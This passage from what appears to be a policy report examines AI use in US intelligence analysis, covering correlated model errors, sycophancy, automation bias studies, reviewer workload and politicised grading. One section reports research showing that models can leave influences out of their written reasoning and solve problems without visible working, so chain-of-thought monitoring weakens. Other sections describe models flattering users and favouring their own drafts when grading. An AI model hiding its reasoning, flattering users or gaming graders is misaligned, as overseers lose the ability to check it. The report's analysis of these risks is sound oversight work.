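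The ranking probably overstates the models' ability somewhat. Experts write their reports to defend a conclusion, so they may leave out explanations they considered and dropped. The judge also rated how well grounded, distinct and useful the hypotheses were, not whether they included the true cause. Even so, the best models can clearly produce alternatives that compare well with professional work, and newer models are already available.

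### Why five agreeing models are weaker than five analysts

An agency might ask five models the same question and be more confident in the answer if they agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose two explanations are equally likely at the outset, and an analyst picks the right one 80 percent of the time. One analyst's choice makes the odds 4 to 1 in its favour. If five analysts work independently and all choose the same explanation, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 to 1, or 1,024 to 1. If five copies of a model are each right 80 percent of the time but always make the same mistakes, their agreement leaves the odds at 4 to 1, because the last four answers add no information.

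Different models fall somewhere in between. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared 568 forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical patterns. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. If *n* forecasters have errors of similar size and the same correlation *r* between every pair, averaging their forecasts is worth about as much as averaging this many independent ones:

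*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Five models with a correlation of 0.77 count as 5 ÷ 4.08, or about 1.2, independent forecasters. Five people would count as 2.3 to 3.6. Adding more models hardly helps, because even a thousand with that correlation would count as only 1.3.

The true gap may be smaller. If every forecaster gives an event a 30 percent chance and it happens, they all miss by the same amount, even if they worked independently. Some of the correlation therefore reflects unpredictable events rather than shared faults. The human range also comes from other research, which may have used different questions. Analysts in one office are also less independent than a crowd of strangers, since they read the same files and each other's drafts. The analysts behind the Iraq estimate, for example, shared an assumption that did not come from software.

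Models still share errors on tests with known answers, where unpredictable events are not a problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among more accurate models. Errors were also more alike among models from the same developer or with the same architecture, so buying from several suppliers, as NSPM-11 encourages, should help a little.

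Shared errors could also reduce disagreement between agencies. If the CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau drafted with the same model, one might never write a footnote disputing the other's judgment, and readers would take the lack of a footnote for agreement.

### When the model agrees with the analyst

A model is also a poor critic if it shifts its answers towards the view the user has stated, a tendency called *sycophancy*. One likely cause is training on human ratings, because people tend to give higher ratings to answers they agree with.

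An analyst might ask a model, "I think the batteries are guarding an arms shipment. What else could explain them?" A sycophantic model would still list alternatives, but it might choose weak ones or rank them too low. The analyst's view would then appear to have been properly tested when it had not. Under ICD 203, analysts should be alert to the influence of existing judgments, and a prompt like this exposes the model to that influence.

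An agency could measure how much a model defers to its user by testing it on old cases whose answers are now known. It would put each case to the model twice, once neutrally and once with the user favouring a wrong explanation. If the model chose that explanation in 20 percent of the neutral runs and 35 percent of the runs where the user favoured it, deference would account for the extra 15 percentage points.

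The simplest precaution is to give the model the evidence without the analyst's opinion or draft. Telling the model to disagree is less useful because it will then object to sound judgments too, so the analyst learns little from the fact that it objected.

### Who owns the analysis?

McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, argued that ICD 203 needs amending for AI tools. McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst then on a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center, described what an AI tool would have to do to meet two of the nine tradecraft standards, those on considering alternatives and on separating evidence from assumptions and judgments.

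His example is a surveillance report on a suspected spy who drove through red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the roadside. Summarizing this as "drove evasively" turns an observation into a judgment. The tool should first give the facts, then add that they may indicate an attempt to shake off surveillance, citing a source for that interpretation. If a later report shows that somebody else was driving, the tool has to revise its conclusion. For each alternative, it should state the assumptions and explain why the alternative is less persuasive than the main judgment.

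McMahon thought AI tools might well meet these conditions. Current models can usually follow an instruction to put evidence, assumptions and judgments under separate headings, but putting each statement under the right one is harder. A model could easily list the unsupported claim of an arms shipment at Port Kessa under "evidence" with a real citation beside it. McMahon also wanted analysts to be able to recreate a tool's findings, but repeated runs of the same model still sometimes reach different conclusions.

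Software can make the separation easier to inspect. *GroundWork* (2026) presents a tool that maps the claims in a set of documents and the relations between them. In its intelligence example, the documents broadly agree that a supply chain is vulnerable but agree less on whether the gap can be closed within five years. The analyst, not the tool, writes two competing judgments and compares the arguments for each. The evaluation relied on worked scenarios and expert feedback, so it does not show that analysts reach better conclusions with the tool.

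The second part of McMahon's argument is that analysts should own their judgments. He proposed adding a requirement to ICD 203 that analysts who use generative AI rely on "their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. Seven months later, ICD 505 made staff accountable for analysis they derive with AI. ICD 505's requirement is weaker, because a person can take responsibility for a paper without having thought it through. McMahon's wording would also be hard to reconcile with finished intelligence that no analyst directed, and the CIA's report of April 2026 may be an example.

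The case for an amendment still seems strong to that extent, but McMahon's wording has two weaknesses. It covers analysts' judgments and deliberately leaves out data processing, although a model that picks which twenty reports an analyst reads has already influenced the judgment. It is also difficult to enforce, and McMahon himself worries that it may become hard to separate what a tool suggested from what the analyst thinks. Agencies could get some evidence by having analysts record a provisional judgment and a probability before they open the machine's draft. This would take a few minutes, and an inspector could later see how often the draft changed the analysts' minds, and in which direction.

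### The case for cheap alternatives

Supporters of AI can reply that people have never been good at considering alternatives. Analysts settle on an explanation early, defend it, and run out of time to look for others. A colleague who keeps objecting becomes tiresome and may be penalised for it, especially when superiors favour the conclusion. A model can produce new alternatives for every draft and reconsider all of them whenever a new report arrives. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), which is about policymaking, similarly suggests using models to question people's interpretations and expose possible biases.

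*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) is sceptical that models reason as people do, but accepts that they can suggest hypotheses a person might not have considered. It cites a study in which investigators found some of the AI assistants' explanations for a crime new and worth exploring, even if ultimately wrong. Many suggestions will be irrelevant, but that is tolerable if one of them is a hypothesis missing from the analyst's matrix, such as that decoys are parked beside real batteries.

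Shared errors do less damage to a list of alternatives than to a majority vote, because the list keeps a correct answer that only one model gave. For 98.4 percent of the questions in the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Agencies should therefore pay more attention to an explanation that only one model proposed than to the number of models that agree.

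If an AI lists twenty alternatives, someone has to cut them to the two or three that a busy reader will tolerate, and an analyst who has already settled on an answer can keep the weakest ones. The paper would then appear to meet ICD 203's standard even though the analyst had not tested the conclusion. It would help to generate the list before anyone drafts a conclusion, and to keep a record of each rejected alternative and the reason for rejecting it.

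The argument for using AI to generate alternatives is persuasive, and stronger than the argument for letting it choose between them. But a good list is useful only if it changes what analysts conclude. An agency could test whether it does by adapting the experiment of Dhami and colleagues. It would give analysts an old case without listing the possible explanations, show a model's suggestions to half the analysts, and count how many in each group found the right explanation.

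## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Under ICD 505, staff are accountable for analysis they derive with AI, so the last check on a machine's judgment is usually a person reading it. In the main experiments on national security decisions, people accepted some bad advice from machines and ignored good advice. But none of the participants were working analysts, and the task was much simpler than reviewing an intelligence assessment.

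### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an *error of commission* by acting on a wrong output, for instance by approving the unsupported sentence about an arms shipment at Port Kessa. A reviewer makes an *error of omission* by failing to act because the machine raised no alert, for instance by never looking for the imagery report on the decoys because the tool had not retrieved it.

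The opposite fault is *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting a machine's output in favour of one's own judgment despite evidence that the machine is more reliable.

Both faults have contributed to deaths. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot air defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to an error in an automated system and partly to an established practice of relying on its automated settings. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

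Intelligence managers have also been wary of AI. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by SCSP and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes managers who banned generative AI or restricted it to narrow uses such as summarising documents. Their caution may have been reasonable, because the models of 2024 made many more mistakes than current ones. A ban would count as algorithm aversion only if there was good evidence that analysts did better work with the tools than without them, and nobody seems to have published that comparison.

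### The aircraft experiments

In 2022, Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who wrote about NSPM-11, and Lauren Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten harder rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of the harder rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. About half of the advice was wrong.

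People who were somewhat familiar with AI relied on it most. With other factors held constant, the least familiar people had a 19 percent chance of changing their answer after the AI's advice, compared with 29 percent for the somewhat familiar and 22 percent for the most familiar. A broader index that included knowledge and practical experience showed a similar pattern, rising from 20 percent to 25 and then falling to 16. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand AI. But the results compare different people, so they do not show that a short course would make an analyst more gullible, and changing an answer was often the right thing to do.

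In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
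| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted figures account for age, sex, practice scores, and participants' background in AI and trust in it. Cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public did. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public sample. West Point's training may explain these differences, but the experiment cannot establish that, partly because the two surveys took place three years apart.

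The public sample's practice scores were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, even with clear images and no time limit. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage remains after adjustment for practice scores, but a reviewer who could not have done the work is still in a poor position to check it.

The figures for not following correct advice are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis counts 516. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. A cadet who answered correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good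 advice. The same problem would make the rates for following wrong advice too low, because a participant whose first answer was wrong had nothing to change when the AI gave the same answer. The gap between cadets and the public would probably remain after a correction, since the public seems to have given more wrong first answers.

These experiments measured only errors of commission, because participants had no chance to overlook something the AI had failed to flag. Participants also chose between two answers with the evidence in front of them, whereas an analyst checking a ten-page draft may need hours to find the one sentence that misrepresents its source.

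### More drafts for the same reviewers

If AI "coworkers" draft key judgments, as the CIA plans, agencies will probably produce more drafts. No agency seems to have published how often its drafts contain serious mistakes or how often reviewers catch them, but suppose that 5 percent of drafts are seriously wrong and reviewers catch 60 percent of those. Out of 1,000 drafts, 50 would be faulty, and reviewers would catch 30 and miss 20. Out of 10,000 drafts, they would miss 200.

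Faulty drafts that get through make up 2 percent of the total whether there are 1,000 drafts or 10,000, so the extra output could still be worth having if each draft answers a question somebody needs answered. But assuming the catch rate stays at 60 percent is optimistic. If a careful review takes half an hour, 1,000 drafts take 500 hours and 10,000 take 5,000, roughly a year's work for three people. Without extra staff, reviewers would have three minutes for each of the 10,000 drafts.

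| Drafts | Faulty | Catch rate | Faulty drafts that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 60% | 20 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 60% | 200 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 40% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 60% | 40 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 20% | 80 |

The last two rows show what might happen with a better model. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has approved 99 sound drafts in a row may not read the hundredth closely. If the error rate fell to 1 percent and the catch rate fell to 20 percent, 80 faulty drafts would get through. That is far fewer than 300, so the better model is still worth using, but it is four times the original 20.

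The review's finding also suggests that the aircraft experiments may understate the problem, because the advice in those experiments was wrong about half the time and an agency would not keep a tool that inaccurate.

Telling reviewers to be more suspicious can also lead them to reject sound drafts. If they rejected 10 percent of the 950 sound drafts in the first example, they would discard 95 good drafts while catching 30 bad ones. Most of their objections would be mistaken, so analysts might reasonably start to ignore them.

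In *Judgment Under Tempo*, an essay in the CIA's journal, Edmondson, a senior analyst in US naval intelligence, considers how speed affects analysts. He argues that digital platforms that reward speed and easily readable output gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that these pressures rarely show up as immediate errors. If he is right, an agency that waited for readers to complain would notice the decline late. Time pressure is also an issue in military targeting, although Kahn and colleagues doubt early reports that operators had only seconds to approve targets from Lavender, an Israeli system.

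### Does it help to read the model's reasoning?

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A reviewer could read it to see, for example, why a model dismissed the possibility of decoys. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by a large group of AI researchers, recommends monitoring this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It also warns that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that developers' choices could make it less useful.

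The text may leave out something that influenced the answer. A sycophantic model could adopt the analyst's view of the batteries and write a tidy argument for it from the reports. Every step might be reasonable, but the reviewer would not learn that the analyst's opinion had swayed the model's conclusion.

A model may also do much of its work without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests advanced models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

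A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures from the institute's tests on mathematics problems. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while models tested earlier had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at following instructions about what to leave out of their written reasoning, although they struggled to do so over very long texts. Because the models had explicit instructions, the tests do not show how often models omit things in ordinary use.

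The 40-minute figure does not carry over directly to intelligence, but a model that can do that much mathematics without writing out its reasoning can presumably weigh three short reports on Port Kessa the same way. This is a bigger problem for selections than for assessments, because a reviewer can compare an assessment with its evidence however the model reached it. When a model flags a phone as a courier's and gives only a score, the reviewer may have little else to examine.

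Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had anticipated some of this in *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), which draws partly on 25 expert interviews. They were also concerned with investigations after an incident, which matter to an inspector general trying to work out months later why a model flagged someone. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues that AI undermines accountability when people cannot monitor it. This is a problem for ICD 505, since staff cannot fully explain a judgment if part of the reasoning behind it is hidden from them.

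Monitoring methods may improve. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many are new and that researchers do not yet understand their limits well. In the meantime, an inspector can learn more from changing the evidence than from reading the model's explanation. Suppose the model's written reasoning relies on the trucks that carry spare missiles. The inspector would first have to make sure that only one report mentions the trucks, and could then run the model 20 times with that report and 20 times without it. If the model concludes that there is an arms shipment in 18 of the runs with the report and 17 of the runs without it, the trucks probably had little to do with the conclusion.

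### How British officials read AI-enriched intelligence

After the review, a decision-maker such as a minister must also judge how far to trust the result. If intelligence is a form of delegation, as Martin argues, analysts who pass some of their work to a model add a second delegation, and the decision-maker depends on them to supervise the model's work properly.

In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), Hughes, Carter and colleagues studied how this might work in Britain. They did the research at the Alan Turing Institute for the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces assessments for the government, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. They held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, then ran an election security exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to fictional output from a plausible AI classifier.

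The officials generally trusted AI more to identify events than to determine their causes. They were also more willing to trust its findings when ordinary sources corroborated them. Relying on corroboration seems sensible, but it would not protect them from circular reporting like that at Port Kessa.

The officials' technical knowledge varied greatly, and they wanted strong assurance that a system worked before relying on it. Hughes and colleagues therefore recommended a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in analysis. They proposed keeping assessments readable for non-specialists, with technical details available on request. They also proposed basic training for decision-makers and short, optional expert briefings immediately before high-stakes decisions that rest on AI, so that a prime minister, for example, would learn a classifier's error rate before deciding how to respond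 to its findings.

Their study is informative about what officials want, but it did not measure whether they trusted the right outputs. The participants also knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than usual. Hughes and colleagues argued that refusing to use AI could breach the British standard requiring comprehensive coverage, because analysts might miss patterns in the data. They also warned that checking AI outputs by hand could use up the time the tools save.

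### Will analysts keep the skills to check?

According to Hughes and colleagues, analysts can judge whether a model's answers are relevant only if their knowledge of the subject exceeds the model's, which isn't guaranteed. Models' knowledge has grown a great deal since 2024, so this condition has probably become harder to meet.

Heavy use of AI could also reduce what analysts know, a process called *deskilling*. In *The Incalculable Element*, an article in the CIA's journal, Brown (2024) worries that AI could become a crutch for analysts. Brown offers an argument rather than a measurement, but the mechanism is plausible. Junior analysts learn by reading raw reports, writing drafts and defending them to more experienced colleagues. If a model writes the first draft, they get less of the practice that would teach them to recognise a bad one. The problem could go unnoticed for years while analysts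 who trained before AI continue to catch mistakes.

AI can also help junior analysts, who can question a model at any hour, ask it to criticise a draft, and spend the time saved learning a language or meeting experts. Whether these gains outweigh the lost practice will depend on how agencies use the tools. Agencies could find out by having a sample of analysts write some assessments without AI each year and comparing the quality over time.

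### Which remedies work?

In a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs for reducing automation bias encourage people to think critically about a machine's output and verify it independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people with little background in AI. Giving a hurried reviewer several pages of a model's reasoning could therefore make their review worse.

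Another remedy is to have people commit to a judgment before they see the machine's. In the aircraft experiments, cadets did this in every round and still followed about 8 percent of the wrong advice. The experiments had no group that saw the advice first, so we cannot tell how much committing early helped. It might make people reluctant to change a wrong answer when the machine is right.

In an agency, the analyst would have to record a first judgment before a model selected the reports or broke the question into parts, which means doing some of the work twice. This is probably practical for key judgments but not for every routine summary.

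The evidence for training is mixed. The cadets' results on automation bias are encouraging, but cadets and the public failed to follow correct advice at almost identical rates, so whatever reduced automation bias may not make people more likely to accept correct advice. Telling reviewers how well a tool has performed should also help, though not everyone will respond. In the nine-country experiment, information about the AI's testing made a substantial difference to people with above-average trust in AI, but less to those who trusted it less.

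Agencies could measure how well their reviewers catch mistakes by planting some in AI-written drafts and counting how many the reviewers find. They would then remove the rest before publication. If reviewers caught 60 out of 100, the true catch rate would probably be between 50 and 70 percent, which is precise enough to show whether a new procedure had made a large difference. Some of the planted mistakes should be omissions, such as leaving the decoys out of a draft on Port Kessa, because a reviewer could check every sentence of that draft and still approve it.

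## Who inside an agency grades AI-written analysis, and how independent are they?

If a reviewer approves a faulty draft, someone may still find the mistake after publication, when agencies grade some of their finished analysis and ODNI grades a selection from every agency. These evaluators work for the same leaders who are responsible for the analysis. The CIA also wants AI to check drafts against the tradecraft standards, so AI could end up grading AI-written analysis.

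### What the graders can order

Under ICD 203, every agency must evaluate its own products against the analytic standards and report on these evaluations each year to ODNI's deputy director for mission integration. The deputy also runs a community-wide programme that reviews selected regions or subjects each year and prepares findings for Congress. ODNI says it evaluates hundreds of products. Agencies use the results mainly to improve training. ICD 203 does not let evaluators withdraw a bad paper, and it does not require anyone to publish the scores.

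Analysts who think a manager has distorted their work can go to the *analytic ombuds*, a senior ODNI official who handles complaints about bias, politicisation and poor tradecraft. Analysts outside ODNI must first use their own agency's procedures, unless they believe these would not keep the complaint confidential. The ombuds can advise, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries, but cannot order a correction.

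The agencies themselves revise and recall products under a procedure set out in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products* (2020). A *substantive revision* changes part of a product without invalidating it. A *substantive recall* withdraws a product because of serious doubts about its information, sources or judgments. Other notices cover administrative problems and breaches of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Agencies must send each notice to everyone who received the original, explaining the reason and what recipients should do. They must also be able to find their own later products that relied on the faulty one.

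| Who | What they can do | What they cannot do | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency and ODNI evaluators | Score products and recommend training | Withdraw a product | Not required; ODNI reports to Congress |
| Analytic ombuds | Advise, arbitrate and open inquiries | Impose a correction | Not required; most work is confidential |
| The agency that issued the product | Revise or recall it | Recall another agency's product | Notices go to recipients |
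| Inspector general | Investigate, obtain records and recommend changes | Order the agency to accept them | Some reports, often with redactions |

ODNI's deputy director for mission integration oversees the community-wide evaluations and the recall procedure, and directly supervises the ombuds. In June 2026, acting DNI Bill Pulte forced out the deputy, Will Ruger, according to a CBS News report cited in Jewish Insider's *Acting DNI Pulte forces out top Gabbard deputy Will Ruger* (2026). The ombuds is supposed to operate independently, which is harder when their supervisor can be removed so suddenly.

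ODNI has also shrunk, from about 2,000 staff in January 2025 to little more than half that by late July 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026). Trump, many Republicans in Congress and some former intelligence officials argue that the office had grown far beyond what Congress intended. Neither Pulte nor the White House publicly detailed the latest cuts, so outsiders cannot tell how many evaluators remain.

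Evaluation can also lapse for ordinary reasons. The Defense Department's inspector general found that US Cyber Command had not held a tradecraft evaluation board since March 2020 because of the pandemic. The boards were voluntary, so stopping them broke no Defense Department rule. The inspector general also found that analysts hired during the pandemic at Cyber Command and three military intelligence centres had received no initial training in ICD 203.

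### How consistently do people apply the standards?

In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman identify three assumptions behind the ICD 203 standards: that people can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture the main elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. If the first assumption is wrong, a paper's score depends more on who graded it than on the paper itself.

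In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues tested a lightly adapted version of ODNI's rating scale. They recruited 15 people with postgraduate training in the humanities and experience of marking essays. After two hours of training, each person used the scale to grade the same 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. The adapted scale covered eight of the nine tradecraft standards, leaving out the one on explaining changes from earlier judgments. For most standards, graders could rate a report poor, fair, good or excellent.

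On a scale from 0 to 1, a single grader's total score had a reliability of 0.37, so a little over a third of the variation in scores reflected differences between the reports. The rest came from differences between graders and from chance. Averaging three graders' scores raised the reliability to 0.61, which the researchers consider just about good, and averaging all 15 raised it to 0.90. They recommend at least three graders.

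The standard on visuals caused much of the disagreement. Without it, three graders reached 0.76, about the same as six graders using the full scale.

According to van Gelder (2019), ODNI already has two raters agree on a score and a third person check it before it goes into a database. Discussing scores might work better than averaging them, or one confident rater might sway the other. Marcoci and colleagues did not test the effect of discussion, and their graders were new to intelligence work. Experienced evaluators may be more consistent, but real reports are harder to grade than self-contained puzzles.

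Even if graders agreed perfectly, their scores might not measure good analysis. Several graders complained of "box-ticking" because the scale gave marks for including something even if it was poor. One felt that it "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". Another noticed that a report could score highly without answering the question. The scale's "accuracy" criterion rates judgments as unclear, conditioned or unconditioned, so it seems to measure how definite a paper's judgments are, not whether they were right. A language model could score well on these criteria without sound reasoning.

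### When a model does the grading

The main argument for automated grading is volume. Suppose an agency publishes 10,000 products a year and has three people grade each product in a sample of 500, or 5 percent. If AI raises output to 100,000 and the number of graders stays the same, they will cover only 0.5 percent. A model could grade every product before publication, when the author can still fix mistakes.

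Nobody seems to have shown publicly that a model can do this reliably with intelligence products. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question posed by the intelligence staff of the Air Force's 55th Wing, asks how to verify that a language model meets the standards on objectivity, political independence and traceable sources, but offers no method. The staff consider the technology too useful to ignore, though they point out that identical inputs can produce different outputs and that models can invent sources. They write that a human analyst who behaved this way "would not be trusted at best".

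A model could easily be more consistent than the graders in Melbourne. But a model that gives a report the same score 20 times may be rewarding its headings each time. Three copies of one model would also not replace three human graders, because the copies share the same faults.

Models can also favour their own writing. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that models including GPT-4 could often recognise their own summaries, and tended to score them above summaries that people considered equally good. Current models may behave differently, but an agency that used the same model to write and grade analysis would still have to check for this bias. It could have people grade a mixture of human and machine drafts without knowing who wrote each one, and compare their scores with the model's. If the model agreed with them on the human drafts but scored its own drafts half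 a grade higher than they did, the bias would be roughly half a grade.

A bigger problem arises if the drafting software can keep rewriting until the grader approves. Suppose the grader wrongly passes a flawed draft 10 percent of the time. If the software submits ten versions with the same flaw, and the grader's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The final paper would carry a passing grade, and nobody would see the rejected versions unless the agency kept them.

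The CIA's tool would still be useful for catching probability words that break the rules or source descriptions that are missing. Its scores should not replace those of human evaluators, who could grade a random sample without seeing the tool's scores.

### The retractions of February 2026

Independence from politics is probably the hardest standard to grade, because the people who set the criteria may have political interests themselves. On 20 February 2026, the CIA announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered 19 intelligence products to be retracted or substantively revised (CIA, 2026). The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members the president appoints, had identified them in a review of hundreds of reports from the past decade. An internal review led by the deputy director, Michael Ellis, agreed that they did not meet the standards.

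The agency's stated reasons were poor tradecraft and a failure to be independent of political consideration. It released redacted versions of three of the products:

- a 2015 paper on pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa
- a 2020 paper on how contraceptive shortages during the pandemic threatened economic development
- a 2021 paper on women's role in white violent extremist movements

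The Federalist's *CIA Yanks 19 Docs ‘Compromised’ By Leftist Activism* (2026), an article in a conservative outlet, defends the retractions, arguing that the papers promoted left-wing views, took sides in other countries' domestic politics, and relied on sources such as International Planned Parenthood Federation, which has a stake in access to contraception. *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he had been sending such reports back for years because they "contain no intelligence". PJ Media's *Biased Spies* (2026) reports that a senior CIA official said career officials had reviewed the flagged reports before the agency acted.

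Critics object to both the review process and its conclusion. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, accepted that analytic integrity matters but argued that professionals should judge it (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products*, 2026). Stabile (2026), in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, notes that the board's members include Devin Nunes, a former Republican congressman who disputed the agencies' findings on the 2016 election. He cites former officials who read the three papers and found no bias or shoddy tradecraft. He also argues that later events support the 2021 paper, because a woman who recruited and produced propaganda for a white supremacist network went to prison for soliciting hate crimes and the murder of officials.

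That does not settle whether the paper met the standards, since careless work can turn out to be right. The complaint about sources is easier to check because ICD 203 calls for products to describe a source's possible bias, and a reader could see whether the paper on contraception did so. The complaint about subject matter is weaker. The directive prohibits shaping a judgment to suit a policy, but it does not treat any topic as inherently political, and intelligence agencies normally write about subjects that interest the government in power.

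The CIA's announcement did not include scores on the nine tradecraft standards. Such scores would have let outsiders compare the 19 products with the ones that passed. The Federalist reports that the board reviewed 300 products and that it is unclear how the board chose them. If it chose at random, 19 out of 300 would suggest that about 6 percent of the CIA's output had similar problems, but that rate could not be applied to the rest of the CIA's output if the board searched for papers on gender and diversity.

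The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* warns that the retractions could teach analysts which conclusions are acceptable. They could teach a model the same thing much more directly if an agency used them to train an automated grader. Such a grader needs examples of bad analysis, and 19 officially condemned products are an obvious choice. It might learn from them to spot biased sourcing, or it might just learn to mark down papers about women and minorities. Nobody has reported that the CIA has used them this way.

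### Are analysts holding back?

Some accounts from 2026 suggest that analysts feel political pressure. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) quotes an article by Shane Harris in *The Atlantic* about an annual survey by the CIA's ombudsman. According to people familiar with the results, the number of employees worried that politics was undermining objectivity had risen significantly since Trump returned to office. The survey is unpublished, and it is unclear how many people answered. Because it is voluntary, worried employees may be overrepresented.

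Jim Himes, the Democrat who will chair the House Intelligence Committee from January 2027, describes similar results from a survey across the intelligence community. He told Reuters that in 2025 the workforce had begun to "feel very real political pressure" and that analysts were hesitant to write on controversial topics, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling*. Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst who worked in Trump's White House until 2025, argues in *What They Want to Hear* (2026) that staff are learning from firings and lost security clearances to keep quiet.

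The administration claims it is removing politics from intelligence. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on its 2025 reorganisation accuses parts of the office of pushing a partisan agenda. It claims that a draft report on long-term global trends broke tradecraft standards to promote an agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President’s national security priorities". But ICD 203 does not require analysis to support a president's priorities. A forecast that contradicts them might be biased or correct, and an evaluator would have to examine the evidence to find out.

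The survey results are hard to assess without the numbers, and Himes has a political interest in the subject. Publishing the response rates and questions, but not the comments, would let outsiders judge the trend without identifying anyone.

### Who writes the model's instructions?

Using AI could reduce self-censorship, because a model has no job to lose. But a manager who wants different conclusions only has to change the model's instructions, and the change will affect every later draft. The manager might tell the model to treat one government's statements as reliable, or to avoid calling a particular movement extremist. NSPM-11 bans "ideological bias" without defining it, so the manager could cite the ban to justify either instruction.

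The ombuds would have difficulty noticing this, because complaints normally come from analysts who have seen someone alter their work, and if a model wrote the draft, there may be no such analyst. The evaluators see the finished product, but ICD 203 does not require anyone to show them the model's instructions or an automated grader's criteria. A criterion that deducts marks for "activist sources" could look like good tradecraft, but its effect would depend on which organisations the agency counted as activist.

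Under ICD 505, agencies audit their own AI, so an audit might examine the instructions, but the auditors would work for the same agency head. Someone outside that chain of command should be able to see the instructions and their history. An inspector could then test a change fairly easily by giving the model 200 old questions under the previous instructions and again under the new ones. If 40 conclusions changed, the inspector would also need to know how many change by chance. If two runs under the old instructions disagreed on 12 questions, the new wording probably accounted for most of the other 28 changes. The inspector could then read the changed answers to see whether they all moved in the direction the leadership preferred.

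Nobody could run this test on human analysts. If agencies kept the instructions and let outsiders examine them, political influence over machine-written analysis could be easier to detect than influence over human analysts.

### What inspectors general can add

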